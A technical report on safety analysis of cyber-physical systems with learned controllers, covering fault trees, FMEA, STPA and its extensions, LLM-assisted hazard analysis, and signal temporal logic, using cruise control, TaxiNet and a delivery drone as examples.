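# Model-based safety analysis of cyber-physical systems with learned controllers

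## Learned controllers and the safety question they raise

In model-based safety analysis, engineers study a model of a system to find ways it could cause harm before anyone uses it. The model may be a diagram of the control structure, a simulator, a small probabilistic model or a set of equations. This report covers cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, such as a moving car or a taxiing aircraft, through sensors and actuators.

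Some of that software now comes from training. A learned component is a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned component that chooses the control actions, alone or together with a perception network, is a learned controller. Learned components make existing methods of safety analysis harder to apply, mainly because nobody can fully specify what the components should do. For example, an engineer can easily state that a car must not hit the car in front, but cannot state what number a network should return for every picture a camera might take.

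### Once round the loop

Adaptive cruise control is the standard small example. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it as long as the gap to the car ahead (the lead car) stays larger than a safe distance. When the gap gets too small, the car follows the lead car instead. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023), a framework that builds a small probabilistic model from simulation runs, divides a system like this into a sampler, a controller, a data holder and a plant.

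At each time step, the sampler collects the car's own speed, the lead car's speed and the gap between them. The controller uses these measurements to compute a single acceleration value. An engine and brakes need a continuous signal, so the data holder produces one from the separate values, in the simplest case by keeping each value constant until the next arrives. The plant is the physical process, here the car itself. As the car speeds up or slows down, the gap changes, and the sampler measures the new gap. The controller, plant and sensors form a closed loop, in which every action changes what the sensors measure next. The lead car's acceleration is an external input, and an analyst trying to make the controller fail will usually vary it.

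### How a controller is learned

Most studies of cruise control use a version from MathWorks, which makes the Simulink modelling software. The original controller in that version involves no learning. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) explains that it uses model predictive control. At each step, a simple linear model predicts how both cars will move over a short horizon, and the controller picks the acceleration that gives the best predicted result while keeping the safe distance. Another conventional design, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

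A network can be trained to replace a conventional controller in two ways. In supervised learning, engineers record what the controller does in many situations and train the network to imitate it. The network then behaves much like the controller in situations where the recordings are dense, but training does not fix its behaviour where they are sparse. In deep reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. For cruise control, Song and colleagues' reward penalises any breach of the safe distance and increases as the car's speed gets closer to its target.

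A reward of this kind differs from a safety requirement because it is a sum. A network that maximises it may accept a small breach of the distance in exchange for speed, depending on the weights the designer chose. Song and colleagues trained controllers for nine industrial models and found that they did not always beat the conventional ones; several failed to balance competing requirements. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared learned and conventional versions of such models and found that the learned ones were larger, with on average 25.7 per cent more core functional blocks and 20.5 per cent more connections.

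### TaxiNet

Cruise control works with a few numbers, but many real systems work from images. The field's usual example of these is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle, so the steering depends entirely on the perception, which is the only learned part.

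Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations for a small version. With cross-track error p in metres and heading error θ in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and over a time step Δt the aircraft moves according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where the speed v is 5 metres per second and L, the distance between front and back wheels, is 5 metres. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees further away from it. The rule gives a steering angle of about −8.1 degrees, a turn back towards the centre. If the network reports 1 metre where the truth is 5, the same rule gives about −5.1 degrees. The controller has done what its designers wrote and the aircraft still turns back too weakly. One such step hardly matters, since the next picture offers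 a chance to correct it. An error that persists from picture to picture can carry the aircraft off the runway.

A reader who meets TaxiNet in the literature should check which TaxiNet it is. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, shrank the pictures to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that a verification tool could handle the network, and Katz and colleagues took over that format. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, worked with a network of 24 layers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a relative with around 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, adds random noise to the pixels. The limits differ as well:

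| Study | Input to the network | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | camera picture from a flight simulator | more than 1.5 m from the centreline |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 × 200 colour pixels | more than 8 m from the centreline, or a heading error above 35° |
| Julian and colleagues | 8 × 16 grey pixels | more than 10 m from the centreline |
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16 grey pixels from an image generator | crossing the runway edge at 10 m |
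| *SAVER* | small picture with added noise | more than 1 m from the centreline after 100 m of taxiing |

An aircraft 5 metres off centre breaks Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement but meets the 8- and 10-metre limits. The studies also report very different results, but they tested under different conditions. In Julian and colleagues' 400 ordinary test runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off centre after 20 seconds. Fremont and colleagues tested a different network with a wider range of starting positions, varied weather, and times of day from 6 am to 6 pm. They found that only 55.2 per cent of some 4,000 runs met their specification and that in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway.

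TaxiNet remains a test case. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still describes autonomous taxiing as unsolved, and treats TaxiNet as a baseline that can locate an aircraft relative to a centreline but not within the airport as a whole.

### Losses, hazards, specifications and failures

The terms for describing harm come from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to a system's stakeholders, such as death, injury or damage. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. An aircraft that has left its taxiway is in a hazardous state even if the grass beside the taxiway is empty. Designers have some control over whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway,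 but not over what is on the grass. The handbook's sample hazards include an aircraft leaving the taxiway and a vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles, the second of which applies to cruise control.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system or component must or must not do. Analysts often write it in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how signals behave over time. A specification for TaxiNet might require that the aircraft's cross-track error never exceed 1.5 metres during the run. This applies to the aircraft, and nobody has a comparable specification for the network because, as Katz and colleagues point out, it would first have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

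The word "failure" has two meanings in this field. To a reliability engineer, a component fails when it stops doing what its designers intended, as when a sensor goes dead or a valve sticks. In the literature on testing and verification, a failure is any violation of the specification, whether or not a component has failed. Older methods of safety analysis are based largely on component failure, but most problems with learned components occur without the component failing in that sense.

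### Fault trees and failure modes

Fault tree analysis works backwards from a single undesired event. The analyst writes that event at the top, such as "car closer than the safe distance", asks what could immediately cause it, and repeats the question for each answer until the branches end in basic faults. Logic gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above, while under an AND gate all of them must occur. If D fails whenever A fails together with B or C, the tree encodes D = A AND (B OR C), and the analyst can calculate the probability that D fails from the probabilities of the basic faults. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains that the method is limited because it treats each event as either happening or not, includes only the faults the analyst judged realistic,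 and requires feedback loops to be cut before the tree can be drawn.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each part of a system can fail, and a team records the causes and effects of each failure. NASA relied on FMEA for years after an early Apollo calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating such probabilities. Many versions score each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this for a medical system with a learned model. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a "non-robust model" scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The largest difference is in the detection score, which rises from 1 to 10. This is a fair warning that the model may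 be wrong without anyone noticing, but an engineer can't tell from the score when the model will be wrong.

Fremont and colleagues repeated the simulated runs in which TaxiNet had violated its specification, replacing the network's estimates of position and heading with the true values. Every run now met the specification. The fault therefore lay in the estimates, even though no part had broken and the network had computed exactly what its parameters determine. Conventional software can also cause harm without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals, as expected, when the legs deployed. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Investigators could trace that failure to a missing requirement, but they could not do the same for a perception network, because it has no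 list of requirements.

An analyst also cannot read the logic directly from the network. With ordinary code, they can fill in the fault tree branch "controller commands too much acceleration" by looking up the conditions that lead to the command, but the network's two million trained parameters contain no such conditions in readable form. The yes-or-no events of a fault tree are also a poor fit when harm builds up from a series of estimates that are each off by half a metre.

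Xie and colleagues conclude that fault trees and FMEA are in general not applicable to systems with learned controllers, but other work disagrees. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, argues that most software failures are simply wrong outputs for given inputs, so the failure analysis of a learned component need not differ from that of a programmed one. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adapts FMEA by treating a model's insufficiencies as its failure modes. "Not applicable" seems too strong, since both methods still work for the brakes, the wiring and the camera, and either can include "wrong estimate" as an entry. But that entry doesn't show which images produce the wrong estimate, how wrong it gets or whether the loop recovers. Finding that out requires running the model or calculating with it.

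### Four kinds of answer

An analysis can end in a list of hazards, a counterexample, a probability or a proof. They support quite different claims.

Analysts produce a list of hazards by working through a description of the system. The list can show that certain routes to harm are credible, even before any code exists, but it may be incomplete in ways the analysis cannot rule out, and it gives little information about how likely each hazard is. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied two such methods to image generators, observes that the result depends heavily on how the analyst maps the system, and that it is hard to check because the predicted failures have not happened yet.

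The remaining answers need a model that we can run or reason about mathematically. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the model as a function M that takes a starting state x₀ and an input signal u, such as the lead car's acceleration over time, and returns an output signal y = M(x₀, u). Each pair (u, y) either satisfies or violates a specification ψ.

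A counterexample is one choice of x₀ and u for which ψ is false, and searching for one in a simulator is called falsification. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the modelled system always meets its specification, and an engineer can replay it to look for the cause. It does not show how often such runs occur, or whether the real vehicle would behave the same way. A search that finds no counterexample is inconclusive. After their 400 good runs, Julian and colleagues searched for small disturbances to the pictures and found sequences that took the same aircraft more than 10 metres off centre.

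To calculate a failure probability, the analyst must also specify a distribution giving how likely each disturbance is. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the failure probability as the chance that a run with disturbances drawn from that distribution violates ψ. Acceptance decisions tend to need this probability, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who calculate the chance that an aircraft using TaxiNet leaves the taxiway, assume that their test pictures are representative of those in operation and that the mix does not shift over time. If the pictures came mostly from dry days, the result would apply mainly to dry days.

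A proof establishes that ψ is true for every x₀ and every u that the model allows, which no number of test runs can do. Its value therefore depends on what the model allows. Katz and colleagues proved that their controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position within its edges, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. The guarantee covers only the pictures that their image generator can produce. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and, for each, computed a set that contains every state the modelled aircraft could reach next, and possibly some that it could not. A cell was safe if those sets never touched the area beyond the runway. They labelled the other cells inconclusive, because either the aircraft may really leave the runway from there or the computed sets may be too large. The aircraft probably does leave the runway when it starts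 close to the edge and pointing outwards.

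## Finding hazards from a model of the system's structure

Engineers can list hazards using only a diagram of what controls what, so they can start while a system is still an idea. The best-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the people and software controlling a system don't keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen even if no part has broken, so the method suits learned controllers. STPA has users in aviation, defence and nuclear power, and the German car industry's association, VDA (2025), lists it as a standard method alongside fault trees and FMEA.

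### From losses to a control structure

The analysis begins with the losses that stakeholders want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to state each hazard as a system and an unsafe condition, such as "aircraft leaves its taxiway", and to link it to the losses it could lead to. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to look only for broken parts. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "aircraft must stay on its taxiway". Other constraints cover what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft come too close, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

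The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops arranged by authority, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's flight crew sits above a brake control unit, which sits above the wheel brakes. The crew can arm the unit, switch it off or brake manually. The arrows show what information can pass between the parts, regardless of how they are physically wired. The diagram can't be run as a simulation.

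Each controller in the diagram has a process model, which is the information it holds about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which turns that information into actions. Analysts use the process model to work out what feedback the controller needs. For example, the brake unit must pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, and it needs the wheel speeds to detect a skid. If no arrow carries wheel speeds to the unit, the analyst has found a design flaw just by drawing the diagram.

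### Unsafe control actions and their causes

The next step takes each control action and looks for ways it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four standard types of unsafe control action. For the braking command in adaptive cruise control, an analyst might write:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake when the gap is below the safe distance |
| Provided | The controller brakes hard on an empty road with another car close behind |
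| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller starts braking too late to keep the safe distance |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes before the gap has recovered |

Every entry includes a context, because braking is unsafe only in some situations. Negating an entry gives a requirement for the controller, such as a limit on how late it may start to brake.

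The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The false signals from its legs made the computer's process model show that the spacecraft had landed, and the control algorithm responded correctly to that false information by disabling the thrusters. In other loss scenarios, a safe command never arrives or the brakes carry it out badly. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

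### The missing control algorithm

With ordinary software, an analyst looking for loss scenarios can read the control algorithm and ask what would make it choose the wrong action. This is still partly possible with TaxiNet, because the network supplies only the process model and the control algorithm is a handwritten steering rule. An analyst can work out how the aircraft would steer after a given wrong estimate, but not which images would cause that estimate.

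Analysts have even less control logic to read when one network turns sensor readings directly into actions. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that the logic is then spread across the whole network, so analysts struggle to isolate the decision behind any one action. Examining every combination of state and action soon requires an unmanageable amount of computation when quantities such as speed and distance are continuous.

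Analysts can fill the gap with a general entry. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a program that searches managers' weekly reports for signs of business risk. They identified 13 control structures and gave the same three possible causes of unsafe actions for each: an inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller and a failure of the controller itself. The first cause applies to any network that makes a mistake, so it does not help an engineer predict when mistakes will happen. The study is more useful on how the models are developed and monitored. It proposes more than 100 mitigations, including peer review, better choice of training data and monitoring of the inputs.

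### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues' method, RL-STPA, examines what the trained controller does instead of looking for its algorithm. It keeps STPA's losses and hazards but replaces the control structure with a breakdown of the mission into phases. Analysts test the controller on each phase separately, add disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, and look for unsafe actions in the recorded flights. The method therefore needs a simulator as well as a diagram. It tests a grid of preset conditions, whereas falsification actively searches for a counterexample.

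The test case was a simulated quadrotor drone delivering packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and drop its load within half a metre of the target. The possible losses were injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The hazards were a breach of the minimum separation from an obstacle, failure to reach the target and failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

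The controller trained on the complete mission for 20 million time steps, with a single reward covering both the task and basic safety. The team then divided successful flights into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They reported results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a point on the other side. They identified four unsafe control actions:

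- The drone does not avoid an obstacle as it approaches.
- The drone makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is present.
- The drone starts to avoid the obstacle too late.
- The drone avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance.

"Obstacle avoidance" is a name people give to a stretch of flight, not a command the network sends, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term. The standard types also fit loosely. The team put weak avoidance under "stopped too soon, applied too long", although that type describes duration rather than strength. They blamed this entry for most of the failures.

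They ran each condition 20 times:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees in still air reduced the success rate to 90 per cent. In winds of 9 metres per second, the drone sometimes responded too weakly and sometimes too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the controller was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles did not vary in size.

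Their results don't support that conclusion. In the baseline runs, with one tree and no wind, the drone broke the minimum separation, but those runs still counted as successes. The team had listed breaking that separation as their first hazard and made maintaining it their first safety constraint. The 100 per cent success rate in still air therefore shows that the drone got round the tree, but not that it did so safely by the analysis's standard. The samples are also small. A drone that failed one run in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, and this one failed once at 4.5 metres per second.

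Based on the analysis, the team added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and training stages at each wind level, with 3 million time steps per stage. They did not report how the retrained controller performed, so the study doesn't show whether RL-STPA can remove the weaknesses it finds. They also warn that the method may miss rare cases and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

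### Extending the diagram back into training

Another approach also models the people and processes that produced the network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled development as well as operation. Qi, Dong and colleagues see this as a serious gap, because a network's mistakes can originate in its data, architecture or training, and watching it in operation may not show which of these is the cause. None of the 31 papers examined the learned component's internals.

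Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses both gaps. They applied it to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA can find the unsafe action "does not provide the correct braking signal". DeepSTPA also covers errors by the developers, such as an incomplete reward function, and weaknesses in particular layers of the network, such as a filter too coarse to pick up enough detail. Including developer errors is useful, since someone chose the reward and can review it. Including layer weaknesses is more doubtful, because Qi and colleagues did not show that their braking network had such a filter or that it would brake better with a finer one. The resulting requirements, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience, are mostly standard practice that an engineer might follow without any hazard analysis.

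In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) do something similar for end-to-end driving, in which one trained model covers everything from sensor readings to the planned path. Their diagram has five stages: designing the training scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. They tested the method on a highway driving function that can ask the driver to take over, and gave 14 examples of unsafe control actions. In one, developers leave out scenes of vehicles weaving between lanes at highway ramps. In another, training puts too much weight on efficient cruising and too little on safe merging. In a third, a safety threshold is so lenient that the car keeps driving itself in unsuitable conditions.

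Kou and colleagues identify possible causes for each unsafe action and derive requirements from them. For instance, if the car detects small objects on the road poorly, the cause may be too few examples in the training data, poor labels or an unsuitable network design. The requirements are then a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and a better design. They also propose monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path, which can trigger responses ranging from a takeover request to shutting the system down, but they give no measurements of how well the monitors work.

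UniSTPA, which Kou and colleagues say effectively decomposes the black box, divides it only into the modules that the model's designers built. Their model has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit connections between them, so an analyst can ask what happens if the perception module passes on outdated information. A model without such modules has no internal connections to draw, and even in this one the analyst has no readable algorithm to examine inside the perception module.

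### Fault trees built from the architecture

Fault trees can also start from a model of the system. Experts usually build them by hand, which *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (Verkuil et al., 2022) calls "resource intensive, subjective, and error-prone". A hand-built tree can also become outdated as engineers change the design. In model-based safety assessment, analysts add faults to the design model, using languages such as AADL or AltaRica, and software helps to calculate the consequences. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) examines this field and concludes that experts still have to identify the hazards and their causes. It also finds that most of the modelled faults arise in operation. This focus suits neural networks poorly, because their weaknesses usually originate in development.

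In component fault tree analysis, each part of the architecture has its own small fault tree. The tree for a camera might show that either a dirty lens or a loss of power leads to "no usable picture" at its output. That output failure becomes an input failure for the perception software, and the chain continues until it reaches a hazard. Engineers who replace the camera can replace its tree without changing the others. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) gives examples in which this structure could make the analysis simpler and easier to reuse.

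In *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)*, Zeller (2022) extended component fault trees to cover neural networks that work as built but still give wrong answers. The extension adds deficiencies, each of which combines a weakness in a component with a condition that exposes it. For example, a network might be poor at recognising people in dark clothing, which matters only when such a person is in front of the camera. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* also separates weaknesses from the inputs that trigger them, and traces the weaknesses to limits in the training data or the model's architecture.

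Suppose a small vehicle stops if either its camera network or its ultrasonic sensor detects a pedestrian. With the sensor broken, a collision could follow from a broken camera or from the network's deficiency:

collision = (camera broken OR network deficiency) AND ultrasonic sensor broken

Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard. This tree has two: a broken camera with a broken ultrasonic sensor, and the network deficiency with a broken ultrasonic sensor. If the designers removed the ultrasonic sensor, the network deficiency would become a cut set by itself. The analyst would then see that a single weakness could cause a collision, even without knowing how often the network misses people.

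In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller reports using the method on the PANORover, a vehicle of this kind with a pedestrian-detecting network, ultrasonic sensors and software that combines their results. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021) describe the vehicle as a self-driving toy. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller found the method feasible and saw it as an advantage that different experts could build the trees for different components. He did not compare the method's list of causes with one from another method or with actual accidents.

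The trees also can't yet be used to calculate failure probabilities, one of the main attractions of fault tree analysis, because nobody has a way to put probabilities on the deficiencies. The parts industry records how often common components break, but no equivalent record exists for how often a particular network will encounter a pedestrian it can't recognise. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks, which calculate with uncertain and connected probabilities, but they would need input probabilities too. He also notes that a single deficiency entry is sometimes too coarse, and that analysts may do better to model the weakness and its trigger as separate events.

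### How much the list can miss

Leveson and Thomas, who originated STPA, write that in every comparison with older methods it found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Kou and colleagues, who also use STPA, rate its cost as high and that of fault trees and FMEA as low. They also place STPA in the later phases of development, whereas the handbook recommends starting before the design exists. Their table reflects their own judgement, as does the one in which Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA. A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and count the real problems each team found and missed.

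Working through four types for every control action makes it harder to overlook an obvious case, but it can't guarantee a complete list. The types cover the ways a command can go wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. An analyst who never considers low sun on a wet road will not list a failure to brake in those conditions, however carefully they fill in the table. Learned components make the relevant contexts harder to anticipate, since a network may fail in conditions that would not trouble a person. The list will also omit every unsafe action by a controller that is missing from the diagram.

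A thorough analysis also gets long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe action for each control action give 80 unsafe actions, and four types of loss scenario for each of those give 320 scenarios. The total grows linearly, at 16 scenarios per control action, rather than exponentially as the paper warns. But people still have to write and check all 320, then revise them whenever the design changes. Extending the diagram into training, as DeepSTPA and UniSTPA do, adds more control actions and therefore more scenarios.

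### Help from language models

Much of this work is filling in a large table according to fixed rules, so several groups have given it to language models. Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite one evaluation in which fewer than half of the outputs were correct and another in which about half were.

They got better results in their own test. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 78 per cent of the unsafe control actions and 98 per cent of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

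The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The handbook illustrates its definitions with hazards from several systems, and the team left these in the list, so 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards outside the braking system. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, which suggests they judged whether each sentence made sense, not whether it helped anyone analyse the brakes. The model may also have seen the handbook during training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages are also based only on what the model wrote, so they don't measure what it left out.

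Language models can list many hazards quickly and cheaply. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and the team merged these into 50 with the model's help. The team says it would not have anticipated some of them, such as the app sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. But 50 is still several times the handbook's recommended maximum, and people had to decide which ones mattered, so much of the work shifted from writing hazards to reviewing them.

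Asking a model for more items doesn't solve this. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which automates the search for unsafe control actions, found that precision, the share of listed items that are correct, fell steadily as the number of extraction queries grew. It used further independent queries to check the results and remove false items. The paper also notes that researchers had no structured dataset of finished STPA analyses, and it introduces one. Without such a dataset, nobody can measure how many unsafe actions a model has missed.

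*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the language model. Its program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the program produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It also checks the text for common faults, including unverified safety standards and requirements too vague to test, and logs every call to the model. If the checks find errors, an engineer must give a written reason before the program will export the report as a PDF or email it.

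Differences in wording make it harder to catch mistakes by comparing several models. The tool's first voting system reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Tetteh and colleagues replaced it with one that counts shared words, but this still missed many matches. A method that compares meanings found agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. The slots also don't guarantee a complete analysis, because the program creates them from a control structure that the language model has written freely. If the model leaves out a sensor link or a human supervisor, the program has no slot for recording what might go wrong there.

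## Stating what counts as unsafe

Engineers describe hazards in ordinary language, but a simulator or verifier needs a formula. To turn "the vehicle fails to keep a safe distance" into a formula, someone has to decide what to measure, where the limit lies and when it applies. In cruise control, a natural measurement is the margin, the gap to the lead car minus the required gap, in metres. The car keeps a safe distance as long as the margin is at least zero.

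### Signal temporal logic

Many studies of cyber-physical systems write their specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), which combines limits on measured quantities with time windows. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give its grammar:

φ := true | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The system's output at time t is x(t), and the function h turns this output into a single number, such as the margin. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The last form, "until", means that φ₂ becomes true between a and b seconds from now and φ₁ holds up to that moment. Other expressions follow from these. "Eventually φ", or F[a,b] φ, means that φ holds at some moment in the window. "Always φ", or G[a,b] φ, means that φ holds throughout the window. "If A then B" is short for "not A, or B".

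Each formula also has a robustness, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates it. The robustness of a long formula comes from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | the value of h(x(t)) |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign changed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the minimum for φ over the time window |
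| eventually φ | the maximum for φ over the time window |

To compute the robustness of "φ₁ until φ₂", we consider each time at which φ₂ is allowed to hold and take the smaller of φ₂'s robustness at that time and φ₁'s lowest robustness up to that time. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values. A trace satisfies the formula if the robustness at time 0 is positive and violates it if it is negative.

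Suppose a simulator records the margin once a second:

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 m | 2 m | −1 m | 1 m |
| Best margin from now until 5 s later | 5 m | 2 m | 1 m | 1 m |

The rule "always keep the gap" is G(margin ≥ 0). Its robustness is the smallest number in the margin row, −1, so the trace violates it by a metre. The rule "if the gap is lost, regain it within 5 seconds" is G(margin < 0 → F[0,5] margin ≥ 0). Each entry in the bottom row is the larger of the present margin and the best margin in the next five seconds, using only the samples that exist. The rule's robustness is the smallest value in that row, +1, so the same trace satisfies it.

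The right rule depends on what the required gap is for. A short dip may not matter if the gap includes some reserve, but any dip is dangerous if the gap is the shortest distance in which the car can stop. The recovery rule also does not account for how deep the dip is. If the margin at 2 seconds were −20 metres instead of −1, the robustness would still be +1, even though the cars might have collided. An engineer who uses this rule needs a second one that sets a hard minimum.

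Whether a run counts as unsafe can also depend on the time window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one run, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and passes 120 shortly afterwards. The robustness is about +0.4, so this run is not a counterexample. In another run, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about −0.2 and makes the run a counterexample.

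Units affect the size of the robustness but not its sign. For example, an aircraft might have to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. At 7 metres and 30 degrees, it has 1 metre and 5 degrees to spare, and the robustness is the smaller number, 1. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the margins are 100 and 5, so the robustness is 5. This matters for search algorithms that try to push the robustness below zero.

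### No formula for a pedestrian

Nobody can write a formula like these that defines a pedestrian or a runway in terms of the pixels in a camera image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this as a grounding problem. Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head would require defining each of those parts in turn.

No one can describe which pictures the network should handle, either. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) calculates that there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying perception systems, notes that very few arrays of pixels make sense as pictures and that we cannot describe which ones do. Checking that a network found every pedestrian in a picture also requires knowing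 where the pedestrians are, which is what the network is meant to determine.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still calls translating such goals into pixel-level specifications a major open issue.

In practice, engineers specify a network's behavior mostly through training examples, which cover only the pictures in the dataset. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds a property that engineers can write down, called resilience. It requires that the network's answer stay the same, or nearly so, for any picture within a small distance ε of a given one. A verifier can check this for some networks. But a network can be resilient and still be wrong, for example if it misses a pedestrian in the original picture and in every slightly altered copy.

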